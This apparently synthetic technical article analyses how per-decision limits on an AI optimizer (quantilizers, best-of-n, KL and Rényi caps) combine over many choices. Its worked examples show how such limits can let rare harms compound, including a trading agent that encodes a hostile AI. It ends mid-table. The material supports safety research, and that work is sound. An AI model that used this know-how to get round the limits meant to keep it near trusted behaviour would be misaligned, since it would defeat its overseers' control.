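# Cumulative Optimization Pressure Across Repeated Bounded Decisions

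## Imperfect models, limited optimizers and repeated decisions

Cumulative optimization pressure is the combined push toward high predicted scores that builds up when an AI system makes a series of choices, each under a limit on how hard it may optimize. A planning system picks actions by their predicted results, and because the predictions contain errors, a hard search for high scores tends to end at actions whose scores are wrong. Limits address this AI safety concern by making the system settle for a modest improvement on ordinary, trusted behaviour. For a single choice, the resulting protection can be stated exactly in mathematical terms and is fairly reassuring. But real systems make thousands of choices, and a bound on each one does not by itself establish much about their combined effect.

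### World models and their errors

A world model is the predictive model a system uses to score or verify its plans. Given a situation and a proposed action or sequence of actions, it predicts what would follow. A chess program is given the rules of the game, so it can compute exactly which position each move produces. A robot arm or a purchasing system has to learn its world model from data, and the data never cover every case. The model error for an action is the difference between what the world model predicts and what would happen if the system took that action.

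Moderate errors do limited damage in a model used only for forecasting, because nothing steers the forecasts toward them. They can do more damage in planning, because a planner compares many candidate plans and keeps the one with the highest prediction, which may be high because of a large error in that plan's favour. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) treats such plans as adversarial examples, meaning inputs that happen to hit a weakness of a learned model. It describes an earlier case from Boney and colleagues in which a plan's true return fell over successive rounds of planning while its predicted return stayed high. In the paper's own tests of two standard planners on publicly released world models, some searches ended in adversarial plans. Clipping the actions to a permitted range removed only some of these plans.

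A better world model helps, but probably doesn't eliminate the problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) strictly above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. The paper proves that such exploitation is essentially unavoidable once the set of policies is large. This definition is strict because a single reversed pair counts, however small the difference between the two policies. Under a looser definition, the paper derives a safe horizon within which a planner can avoid exploitation.

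### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts know a simpler version of the problem that doesn't involve a learned model. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers three options, each with a true value of zero. An analyst estimates each value with an independent random error whose standard deviation is one. In one run the estimates might be −0.7, 0.2 and 1.1. The analyst picks the third option, expects 1.1 and gets 0. Over many runs the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. Choosing the highest estimate creates this bias, even though each estimate is unbiased on its own.

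The expected disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then often the best one. It shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported, and in a 2007 correction Smith and Winkler attributed the original figures to a simulation error. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first reported, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations, the expected disappointment is 0.21.

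The overestimate grows with the number of candidates, though slowly if the errors follow a normal distribution. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) restates the classical result that the largest of N independent standard normal draws averages at most √(2 log N). If the candidates are equally good, the average overestimate is therefore at most about 3.7 standard deviations for 1,000 candidates and about 5.3 for a million.

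The choice itself can still be a good one. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is an overly optimistic estimate of the chosen option's value. If every estimate is equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options, the top scorer is still the right choice, and the analyst only has to discount the estimated gain.

Errors in a world model are seldom that well behaved. They tend to be largest where data are thin, and optimization can lead straight to those regions. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which an analyst follows standard good practice. The model is accurate and calibrated on past data, treatments in those data were randomly assigned, and the analyst splits the sample. The treatment that the model ranks highest has a predicted outcome more than half as good as the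 best attainable one, but its true outcome is zero. The model was accurate on average over the treatments in the historical data, but the optimized treatment shifted the distribution to a region where the model was badly wrong. Discounting the estimate would not help, because the analyst would still have chosen a worthless treatment when an excellent one was available.

### A reference policy and three ways to stay near it

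The limits on optimization all start from a reference policy, a trusted way of acting such as imitating humans. The optimized policy is how the system acts when it selects for high predicted score. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely an action is under the optimized policy than under the reference policy. The argument for using human behaviour as the reference is that people have taken these actions before, with mostly tolerable results. In *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, Vanessa Kosoy describes the reference distribution as defining the domain in which the score is well behaved. The score may be meaningless outside that domain.

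Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper*, explains that a quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the reference policy's actions, ranked by predicted score. A 0.1-quantilizer that imitates a human driver would take the manoeuvres such a driver might make, discard the nine-tenths with the lowest scores, and draw one from the rest in proportion to how often the driver makes them. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines this formally. An action above the cut-off gets its reference probability divided by q, an action below it gets zero, and the action at the cut-off gets the remaining probability. So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy. With q = 1 the system imitates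 the reference policy, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions that policy might take.

Best-of-n sampling is cruder and much more common. The system draws n candidates from the reference policy, scores them and keeps the top one. An action can be selected only if it appears among the n draws. The chance of that is at most n times its reference probability, so the likelihood ratio never exceeds n.

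A KL cap limits an average. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, taken under the optimized policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$$

Here π is the optimized policy and ρ the reference policy. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.718. Developers of language models commonly subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward during training, which discourages divergence without capping it. For best-of-n, researchers long treated the formula log n − (n−1)/n as the exact divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. For instance, if the reference policy produces one of two outputs with equal probability, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about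 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without bound as n increases.

| Limit on one choice | Largest likelihood ratio | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 10 | at most 2.30 nats |
| Best-of-10 | 10 | at most 1.40 nats |
| KL cap of 2.30 nats | no fixed ceiling | at most 2.30 nats |

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) favours KL divergence because it heavily penalizes a policy for doing what the reference policy almost never does, so very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the reference policy stay very unlikely. That is true when the KL cap is small enough for the outcome in question. If a disaster has a reference probability of 1 in 1,000, a 0.1-quantilizer can raise it to at most 1 in 100. A policy limited only by a KL cap of 2.30 nats, the same figure as the quantilizer's, can raise it to about 43%, because it can use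 its whole KL allowance on that one outcome.

How much optimization is too much depends on the errors in the score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) computes best-of-n exactly in a small artificial problem where the true reward, meaning what the designers care about, is known. The reference policy earns a true reward of 0.31. As n grows, the true reward first rises to about 0.68, then falls toward 0.10 as selection concentrates on a single output that the score overrates. A designer who sees only the score has no direct way to find the n at which the true reward peaks.

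### The guarantee for a single choice

What Taylor's quantilizer offers is a bound that holds without any knowledge of where the errors are. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, zero or more, which the score leaves out. Since no action is more than 1/q times likelier than under the reference policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]=\sum_a \pi(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a \rho(a)\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[c]$$

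A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is thus at most 10 times the reference policy's, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. The same algebra shows that best-of-n has an expected cost at most n times the reference policy's.

Suppose the reference policy chooses evenly among 100 actions. Ninety-nine are harmless, one causes 100 units of harm, and the world model scores the harmful one highest. The reference policy's expected harm is 1 unit. A maximizer takes the harmful action every time and causes 100 units. A 0.1-quantilizer chooses evenly among the top ten and causes 10 units on average, which is exactly the bound, so the worst case can occur. Carey restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy has a better guarantee against it. All the harm could come from whichever action's probability a strategy raises most relative to the reference policy. A strategy that takes an action the reference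 policy never takes has no guarantee.

The bound holds only if the unscored part of the value has an upper limit. Carey shows that if unscored benefits can be arbitrarily large while unscored losses are limited, either plain optimization or plain imitation has the better guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee. The bound also depends on the reference policy. If that policy often makes the mistake that the score rewards, limiting the optimizer to ten times the policy's loss gives little protection. In the same artificial problem, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* tests a second scoring rule, whose error lies close to ordinary behaviour. Under this rule, even a deliberately bounded optimizer ends with a score of 0.87 and a true reward of about 0.04.

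Carey's modest experiments give mixed support for quantilizers. He trained agents on altered versions of three standard tasks (a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game) with scores that agents could exploit. In all three, the plain optimizers scored high but did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better at it. The quantilizers clearly beat simple imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. Pinball should have been the favourable case in theory, since it was the only task where the guarantee applied.

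Each task in those experiments takes many steps. Carey fitted the tasks to the theory by treating an entire policy as one action and ranking complete demonstrations by their score, so one limit of 1/q covers the whole episode. This differs considerably from applying the limit afresh at every step.

### A thousand mild choices

Suppose a hospital lets an agent order its medicines, and the agent places 1,000 orders in a year. For each one, the agent uses a world model of demand and spoilage to rank the orders an experienced pharmacist might place, then picks at random from the top tenth. Each choice is only mildly optimized. But the same world model scores all 1,000 orders, and it overstates how long certain refrigerated drugs keep, so it scores large orders of them too high.

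The guarantee covers each order taken alone, from the first to the 638th. Whether the factor of 10 also holds for the whole year depends on whether the harms of single orders add up or the likelihood ratios multiply. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Kosoy extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and describes the extension as a generalization of the repeated game under an assumption that costs are independent.

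"Repeated" can mean several things, and the hospital agent example fits each with small changes. So far, the orders have been steps in one plan. Each order changes the state of the stockroom for the next one, so the pharmacist's expected cost at order 638 depends on the state left by the agent's first 637 orders, which a pharmacist might never have allowed.

Repeated rounds of self-improvement have the same structure, since each accepted change becomes the starting point for the next. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes a language-model system that keeps any change that measures as a gain. If a change does harm of size e and the measurement has random error with standard deviation e, about 16% of such changes pass. The measurements of those that pass overstate their effect by 1.53e on average, so a loop that relies only on its own measurements would record steady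 progress, with an average gain of about half of e for each step that actually lost e.

Now suppose 1,000 hospitals each run a copy of the agent for a single order. The deployments are separate, so no hospital's order affects another's stockroom or depends on another's history. But the copies share the same world model, including its flaw about refrigerated drugs, so their mistakes may not cancel out as unrelated mistakes tend to.

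Agents can also cause harm by acting at the same time. Suppose the 1,000 agents all order from one wholesaler on the same morning. One unusually large order from a hospital is harmless, and a pharmacist somewhere places one every week, but a few hundred at once would empty the warehouse. Estimating the harm from each order separately would miss this shortage, because no single order causes it.

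## When harm adds up over repeated mild choices and when it multiplies

The hospital agent is at most 10 times as likely as the pharmacist to place any given order, but it can be 100 times as likely to place a given pair of orders and 1,000 times as likely to place a given run of three. If each bad order wastes only its own box of drugs, the agent's expected waste over the year can stay within 10 times the pharmacist's. But when harm requires a particular combination of orders, the agent's likelihood of causing it, relative to the pharmacist's, can grow with each order in the combination.

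### Likelihood ratios multiply

Take T choices in a row, and write a_t for the action at step t and h_t for everything that happened before it. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the actions and of the environment's responses. The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so the responses cancel when one divides the optimized policy's probability by the reference policy's:

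$$\frac{P_\pi(\text{trajectory})}{P_\rho(\text{trajectory})}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\rho(a_t\mid h_t)}\;\le\;\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{T}$$

An event is a set of trajectories, so the same factor limits how much the probability of any event can grow. If the reference policy causes a disaster with probability p, the optimized policy may cause it with probability up to p/q^T. Suppose q = 0.5, so that no choice more than doubles the probability of any action. Over 20 choices the factor reaches 2^20, or about a million, and a one-in-a-billion disaster can become a one-in-a-thousand disaster. After 30 choices the cap exceeds 1 and no longer limits the probability. With q = 0.1, the cap reaches 1 after nine choices.

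A simple example shows that harm can reach this bound. Suppose the reference policy chooses heads or tails at each of 20 steps by flipping a fair coin, and the score counts heads. At every step the better half of the reference policy's actions is heads, so a 0.5-quantilizer picks heads every time. If harm occurs only when all 20 choices are heads, the reference policy causes it once in 1,048,576 runs on average, and the quantilizer causes it in every run. If the harm also needs an unrelated accident with a chance of 1 in 1,000, its probability is about one in a billion under the reference policy and one in a thousand under the quantilizer, as above. Someone inspecting any single step would see a choice that the reference policy makes half the time.

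The harm in this example reaches the full product because the score favours exactly the choices that do harm together. The quantilizer makes one sequence certain and the other 1,048,575 impossible, so it would never cause a harm that required even one tail. If someone picked the harmful sequence at random, the quantilizer would produce it just as often, on average, as the reference policy. The full product is therefore a worst case, and reaching it requires some alignment between the score and the harm. A world model that makes the same mistake at every step can create that alignment.

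### Costs that add up

Now suppose each order does its own damage. Order t has a hidden cost c_t(a_t), zero or more, that depends on that order alone, and earlier orders do not affect the situation in which the agent places later ones. The guarantee for a single choice then applies to every term of the sum:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t(a_t)\Big]=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_\pi[c_t(a_t)]\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_\rho[c_t(a_t)]$$

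The factor is 1/q however many orders there are. If the pharmacist's orders waste $5 each on average, 1,000 of them waste $5,000, and the agent's 1,000 orders waste at most $50,000. The same reasoning applies to rare accidents that a single choice can cause by itself. If each of the reference policy's choices has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing disaster, 20 choices have a chance of about 20 in a billion, and a 0.5-quantilizer's 20 choices have a chance of at most 40 in a billion.

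When costs do not add up in this way, the factor of 1/q can fail after only two choices. Taylor considers two independent games whose scores are added together. In each game, the agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and scores that amount, while the reference policy picks uniformly at random. With q = 1/8, an agent that quantilizes each game separately draws both numbers from the range 0.875 to 1. The reference policy produces such a pair with probability 1/64, so if all the hidden cost lies in those pairs, the agent's expected cost is 64 times the reference policy's. An agent that quantilizes the pair as one choice draws uniformly from all pairs that sum to at least 1.5, so its expected cost is only 8 times the reference policy's under the same assumption.

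The joint method averages a total score of about 1.67, compared with 1.875 for the separate quantilizer and 1 for the reference policy. In this example, it keeps about three-quarters of the separate quantilizer's gain over the reference policy, with an eighth of the worst-case harm.

Taylor then assumes that the hidden cost of a pair of actions is the sum of a separate cost for each action. Under this assumption, quantilizing each action separately keeps the expected total cost to at most 1/q times the reference policy's, by the derivation above. Kosoy describes the setting as a sequence of independent games in which both the score and the cost add across games.

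The guarantee holds here because harm is additive, meaning that the harm from one action is the same whatever the agent did in the other games. Independence alone is not enough. The two number games were independent when the factor came out at 64, and so were the coin flips. Separate draws are what allow the ratios to multiply.

### Harm that takes several decisions

Taylor warns against assuming that costs add, using the example of a trading agent that either buys or sells one share of Google every minute. The reference policy does each half the time. Another computer records every trade as a 0 or a 1, and after a million trades it runs the file as a program. An agent whose trades spelled out the source code of a hostile AI would launch that AI. Yet the reference policy makes each trade with probability one half, so anyone who assumed additive costs would conclude that this agent was at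 most twice as costly as the reference policy.

She does not think separate quantilization would lead to this outcome, and her intuition is that it is usually safe. The trading agent shows only that the additive assumption would also allow something terrible. She leaves open whether a weaker assumption about costs could allow separate quantilization and still rule out the trading agent.

Many ordinary harms probably fall between the two extremes. Suppose the hospital's refrigerator overloads if at least 10 of a week's 20 orders are large, and the pharmacist places a large order one time in ten, regardless of what is already in stock. The pharmacist then overloads it in about 1 week in 140,000. A 0.5-quantilizer that ranks the large orders highest places them one time in five and overloads the refrigerator in about 1 week in 385. Doubling the probability of each large order therefore makes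 an overload about 360 times as likely, which is far less than the factor of about a million that the product bound allows, but far more than a factor of 2. The agent from the earlier example, with q = 0.1, would place only large orders and overload the refrigerator every week.

### When earlier choices change the situation

In practice each order changes the stockroom for the next one. The additive bound can survive this, though it needs a stronger premise. Let the cost at each step depend on the history as well as the action. At any given history, the quantilizer's expected cost for that step is at most 1/q times what the reference policy's would be at the same history. So suppose that the reference policy's expected cost for one step is at most ε at every history the agent can reach. Then

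$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(h_t,a_t)\Big]\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{h_t\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\rho(\cdot\mid h_t)}\big[c(h_t,a)\big]\;\le\;\frac{T\varepsilon}{q}$$

In the middle expression, the histories come from the optimized policy and the actions from the reference policy. For the hospital, we assume that a pharmacist who took over from the agent at any point in its year would waste at most $5 on average with the next order. The agent's 1,000 orders then waste at most $50,000, as before.

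This premise is the weak part of the argument, because the agent may leave the stockroom in a condition that no pharmacist's record covers. The coin example shows how large the difference can be. Over a whole run, the reference policy's expected harm is less than a millionth of a disaster. It reaches 19 heads in a row only about once in 524,288 runs, while the quantilizer does so in every run. If we count the harm at the flip that produces the twentieth head, the reference policy's next flip after 19 heads causes the disaster half the time. So ε is half a disaster, and the bound allows an expected 20 disasters in a run that can contain only one.

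The usual defence of the premise relies on people's knowledge of their own errors. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey argues that a teacher may forget to include some failures in the score but ought not to leave out mistakes that the teacher often makes. He adds that no method can guarantee good performance without some such assumption. The argument seems reasonable for situations where the teacher has experience, but it does not cover those that no human operator has reached. In those situations, there are no frequent mistakes to remember, and a system that learned to imitate people has no examples to imitate.

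A reference policy can also be harmful from the start. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an environment with a good state, whose true reward is slightly less than 1, and a corrupt state, whose observed reward is 1 but whose true reward is 0. One action leads to the good state and all the others to the corrupt one. Two standard ways of adding randomness to an agent's choices leave it in the corrupt state almost all the time, whatever the amount of randomness, because nearly every random action leads there. A quantilizer that took uniformly random actions as its reference would do no better. Its guarantee would hold, but would only limit the harm to a small multiple of a level already close to the maximum.

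According to the same paper, sampling among high-scoring policies may not help either, because different policies may all lead to the same corrupt state. So a designer who limits whole plans rather than single steps still needs a reference policy that mostly avoids such states.

Taylor is also concerned that, even when the reference policy takes ordinary actions in ordinary situations, a quantilizer may keep most of the policy's expected harm and lose the benefit that used to cancel it. Small actions can have large consequences through long chains of events, and most of them may turn out either very good or very bad. Suppose half of the reference policy's actions eventually do 100 units of good and the other half do 100 units of harm. People who act this way break even on average, so their record looks harmless. But the hidden cost c counts only the harm, so the reference policy's expected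 cost is 50 units. A 0.5-quantilizer whose score happened to favour the harmful half would cause 100 units of harm every time without violating its guarantee.

Kosoy's extension of quantilization to changing situations replaces the premise about every history with a limit on how often the agent visits each state.

### A chain of 99th-percentile actions

One contributor to an online discussion of quantilizers pointed out that taking a hundred 99th-percentile actions in a row is not the same as picking a 99th-percentile plan. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, and under the reference policy each step's score is an independent normal draw with a standard deviation of one. An action at the 99th percentile scores 2.33 above average, so 100 of them score 233 above average. The total score of a plan has a standard deviation of only 10, so this plan is more than 23 standard deviations above average, and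 the reference policy would produce a total that high less than once in 10^100 attempts. A plan at the 99th percentile scores just 23 above average in total, which 100 actions at about the 59th percentile would achieve.

The coin example, with 20 flips and a score that counts heads, allows an exact comparison of limits on single flips with limits on whole sequences:

| Limit | Average number of heads | Chance of 20 heads |
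|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| Each flip, q = 0.5 | 20 | certain |
| Whole sequence, q = 0.5 | 11.8 | 1 in 524,288 |
| Whole sequence, q = 0.1 | 13.9 | 1 in 104,858 |
| Each flip, q = 0.891 | 11.2 | 1 in 104,858 |

The last row limits each step equally to keep the total factor at 10 over 20 flips. Each flip can then have a factor of only 10^(1/20), or about 1.12, which corresponds to q = 0.891, so the quantilizer discards only the worst 11% at each step. Quantilizing the whole sequence with q = 0.1 has the same worst case and produces more heads. For the hospital agent's 1,000 orders, a total factor of 10 would allow almost no optimization, because the agent could discard only the worst 0.23% of the pharmacist's possible orders each time.

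Limiting the whole plan gives a much better guarantee than limiting each step, but one reason to limit the steps is that it takes less computation for the same strength of selection. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but best-of-n sampling approximates it with little computation when n is small. Drawing two candidates at each of 20 steps takes 40 draws and can raise the probability of some trajectory by a factor of nearly a million. Drawing two complete 20-step plans and keeping the better one also takes 40 draws, but the factor is at most 2. To select equally hard among complete plans, a system would have to generate and score about a million of them.

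The other reason is that designers often want an unusual result. Nobody expects a 99th-percentile plan of ordinary human work to cure cancer in a year. To do something people have never done, an agent must leave the range of what people do, and designers can then no longer rely on a reference policy based on human behaviour to ensure a safe outcome. A long chain of individually moderate actions may well still be safer than an unrestricted search for the best plan, but the quantilizer theorem does not prove it.

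### Counting the selection in bits

Measuring selection in bits makes the multiplication easier to follow, because bits add. Picking from the top fraction q applies log₂(1/q) bits of selection, which is 1 bit for q = 0.5, 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 6.6 bits for q = 0.01. (This is the maximum divergence in bits instead of nats; a bit is about 0.69 nats.) Making an event certain takes at least log₂(1/p) bits, where p is its reference probability, so a one-in-a-billion event takes at least about 30 bits. The coin quantilizer applies 20 bits in a run, exactly enough to single out one sequence of 20 flips. The hospital agent may apply up to 3,322 bits in a year.

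One argument against quantilizers, based on this count, is that a quantilizer with q = 2^(−n) scores about as well as a perfect maximizer limited to strategies describable in n bits, give or take a constant number of bits.

The quantilizer can match the maximizer if the reference distribution favours short descriptions. The best strategy with an n-bit description then has a probability of at least 2^(−(n+c)) for some constant c, so a quantilizer with q = 2^(−(n+c)) must pick that strategy or one that scores at least as well. The maximizer can also match the quantilizer. If a fixed pseudo-random procedure draws a long list of strategies from the reference distribution, a strategy from the top 2^(−n) fraction will almost certainly appear within the first few multiples of 2^n entries. The maximizer can specify that strategy by its position on the list, which takes about n bits, plus a fixed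 number of bits for the procedure. On this argument, quantilizing is just another way of restricting an AI's output, an old idea that safety researchers had already found unsatisfactory.

The equivalence applies to scores but not to harm, which quantilizers are meant to limit. A maximizer limited to n bits always takes the highest-scoring strategy it can describe. If the world model mistakenly gives the top score to a harmful plan with a short description, the maximizer picks that plan every time, however improbable it was under the reference policy. With a fixed language for describing strategies, the maximizer therefore lacks the quantilizer's worst-case limit of a factor of 2^n. It would have that limit if its options were 2^n fresh random draws from the reference policy, as in best-of-2^n sampling.

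The assumption about short descriptions also fails for the reference policies people usually propose. People are not more likely to do something because a short computer program can specify it. A program of a few hundred bits might specify something that no pharmacist would ever do, and a quantilizer based on pharmacists would then be very unlikely to do it.

The constant also matters because it could easily be many times larger than the 3.3 bits of selection the agent has for one order with q = 0.1. We can therefore learn almost nothing about a single mild choice from the equivalence. Over a year, the agent has 3,322 bits, or about 415 bytes, which is enough for a short program. Taylor's trading agent makes a million choices at one bit each, for a total of about 125 kilobytes.

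These totals are upper limits, and an agent may use its bits for unrelated goals. Whether it does depends largely on what the score at each step measures. If the hospital agent ranks each order by that order's predicted cost, a harmful combination can arise only as a side effect, for example if the world model consistently overrates large orders. If it ranks each order by the predicted effect on the whole year's budget, all 3,322 bits go toward the same goal, and the agent can choose today's order because of what it will make possible in a later one.

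## How divergence from a trusted policy accumulates along a trajectory

The hospital agent's 3,322 bits for the year are the logarithm of the largest factor by which it could raise the probability of any sequence of orders. KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this factor over the sequences the agent produces, and it also adds up across choices. Designers can therefore set a divergence budget, a cap on the total divergence from the reference policy over a trajectory, and divide it among the steps. But a KL budget gives much less protection against rare disasters than an equal budget of maximum divergence.

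### Why KL divergence adds up

As before, a_t is the action at step t and h_t is everything that happened before it. Write o_t for the environment's response and μ for the probability of that response, given the history and the action. The μ terms cancel, as they did in the product bound, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\pi\|P_\rho)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,\mu(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)}{\rho(a_t\mid h_t)\,\mu(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)}\Big]=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{h_t\sim\pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\big]$$

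To get the right-hand side, we hold the history fixed and average the log ratio over the next action. This average is, by definition, the KL divergence of that step at that history. The divergence of the trajectory is therefore the expected sum of the divergences of its steps, with histories drawn from the optimized policy, even if the steps are not independent. If each step's divergence is at most κ nats at every history, the divergence over T steps is at most Tκ nats.

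Cohen and colleagues use this identity to limit an agent's divergence over its whole lifetime. They define this lifetime divergence as a maximum over everything the agent might observe, so the limit holds in any environment. They interpret the KL divergence as the evidence that someone watching the optimized policy act, without knowing which of the two policies it was, would gain on average that it was the optimized one.

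For the hospital agent, the chain rule gives 2.30 nats per order and about 2,303 nats for the year. This equals the 3,322 bits because every order a quantilizer can place has the same likelihood ratio, so the average and the maximum are equal. A budget of 1 nat for the year would leave 0.001 nats per order. If the trusted policy were equally likely to choose either of two options, that would let the agent pick the higher-scoring one 52.2% of the time.

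### From nats to the probability of a disaster

A total in nats doesn't tell a hospital how likely a disaster is. The data-processing inequality makes the conversion: merging outcomes into coarser groups can never increase the KL divergence. So sort all trajectories into two groups, those with the disaster and those without. If the disaster has probability p under the reference policy and x under the optimized policy, and the total divergence is at most K, then

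$$x\log\frac{x}{p}+(1-x)\log\frac{1-x}{1-p}\;\le\;K$$

For a one-in-a-million disaster, a total divergence of 0.01 nats allows the probability x to reach about 0.0016, 1 nat allows 0.095, and 10 nats allow 0.76. From 13.8 nats (the natural logarithm of a million) onward, the bound no longer limits x, so the disaster can be certain. An agent that diverges by 0.001 nats per order reaches that point after 13,816 orders, or a little under 14 years at the hospital.

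An agent can reach these figures if the disaster depends only on its own choices. With 0.01 nats, the policy could cause the disaster in 0.16% of runs and otherwise behave exactly as the reference policy does when nothing goes wrong.

So a small average divergence allows a rare event to become much more likely, here by a factor of about 1,600. When x is small but much larger than p, this rise requires a divergence of roughly x log(x/p), as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) point out in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The required divergence is proportional to how often the policy causes the event, but depends only logarithmically on how rare the event used to be. Kwa et al. searched for text that a reward model (a learned scoring model) would rate highly, and the best example had a probability of about 1 in 10^582 under the original language model. Producing it 1% of the time would require a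 divergence of only 13.35 nats, though it would raise the average reward by just 0.026 or so.

The rise can also greatly increase expected harm. Suppose a disaster does a million units of harm and has a reference probability of one in a trillion. Raising that probability to one in a million requires a KL divergence of only about 0.000013 nats, but it increases the expected harm from a millionth of a unit to 1 unit. A limit on KL divergence therefore gives no guarantee on expected harm like the quantilizer's.

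Kwa and colleagues prove a general version for scores. If the scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. If the tails are light, a KL cap limits the average score. The two reward models they tested looked light-tailed, which is some reassurance, but they expect that future reward models may have heavy-tailed errors.

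The total divergence can also be small even when the policies diverge greatly at one step. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a context that arises with probability p and in which the policies differ by 1 nat. If they agree everywhere else, the total is p nats, which can be arbitrarily small. When p is small, an estimate of the total from sampled trajectories would probably miss the context.

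### Rényi divergence

Rényi divergence gives more weight to large likelihood ratios. Its order α, a number greater than 1, sets how much more:

$$D_\alpha(P_\pi\|P_\rho)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\Big(\frac{P_\pi}{P_\rho}\Big)^{\alpha-1}\Big]$$

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the maximum divergence as α grows without bound. For a given pair of policies, it never decreases as α increases.

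Divergences of finite order α also add up across steps, on the stricter condition that each step's divergence is at most κ at every history. If we fix the history and average over the last action, the last step's ratio contributes a factor of at most e^((α−1)κ) to the expectation. This bound doesn't depend on the history, so we can take it outside the expectation and repeat the argument for the step before. After all T steps, the expectation is at most e^((α−1)Tκ), so the total divergence is at most Tκ.

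The limit has to hold at every history, not just on average. Suppose an agent copies the reference policy except in a situation that arises in one run in 1,000, where its order-2 divergence is 20 nats. The divergence averaged over runs is only 0.02 nats, but the total order-2 divergence is 13.1 nats, because the expectation that defines it comes almost entirely from the rare situation.

To bound an event, merge the trajectories into two groups again and keep only the term for the disaster:

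$$x\;\le\;\big(p\,e^{D_\alpha}\big)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$$

With a total of 1 nat, the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster can rise to at most about 0.0016 at order 2 and about 0.00001 at order 10. With 10 nats, the limit is 0.15 at order 2 and 0.76 for KL. The bound still becomes useless at 13.8 nats for every order.

### Total variation

The total-variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It has no units and ranges from 0 to 1. We can run both policies side by side, sharing random numbers so that they choose the same action as often as possible. If the distance at each step is at most κ for every history, then while their histories match, they pick different actions at each step with probability at most κ. They therefore stay identical for T steps with probability at least (1−κ)^T, so the distance between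 their trajectory distributions is at most 1−(1−κ)^T.

With a distance of 0.001 per step, the outcome can change in up to 63% of runs of 1,000 steps. An agent reaches that figure if it has a 0.001 chance at each step of doing something the reference policy never does, and otherwise follows that policy. Slightly shifting the probabilities of actions the reference policy already takes has far less effect. For example, a coin that lands heads 50.1% of the time is also at a distance of 0.001 per flip from a fair coin, but the distance between their distributions over sequences of 1,000 flips is only about 0.025.

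A limit on total variation distance lets the probability of any event rise by the same amount, however rare the event is. With a limit of 0.01, the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster can rise to about 1%, and so can that of an action the reference policy would never take. Cohen and colleagues prove that a score-maximizing agent under such a limit raises the probability only of actions with the highest expected score. Moving 1% of probability uses the same amount of the limit whichever action receives it, so moving it to a familiar action that scores slightly less would only reduce the agent's expected score. This happens even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of the trusted one.

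### Comparing the measures

The direction of the KL divergence also matters. Many papers on training language models average the log ratio under the older policy instead of the new one. The chain rule still holds, with histories drawn from the older policy, but outcomes that the older policy almost never produces carry almost no weight in the average. If the total divergence in this direction is K nats, an event that is very rare under the older policy can have a probability of up to about 1−e^(−K) under the new one, which is 1% for 0.01 nats and 63% for 1 nat. This limit is nearly the same whether the event's probability under the older policy was one in a million or zero.

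The table assumes 1,000 steps, with the measure at most 0.001 at each step and every history.

| Measure | How T steps combine | Highest chance of a one-in-a-million event | What one must know to compute it |
|---|---|---|---|
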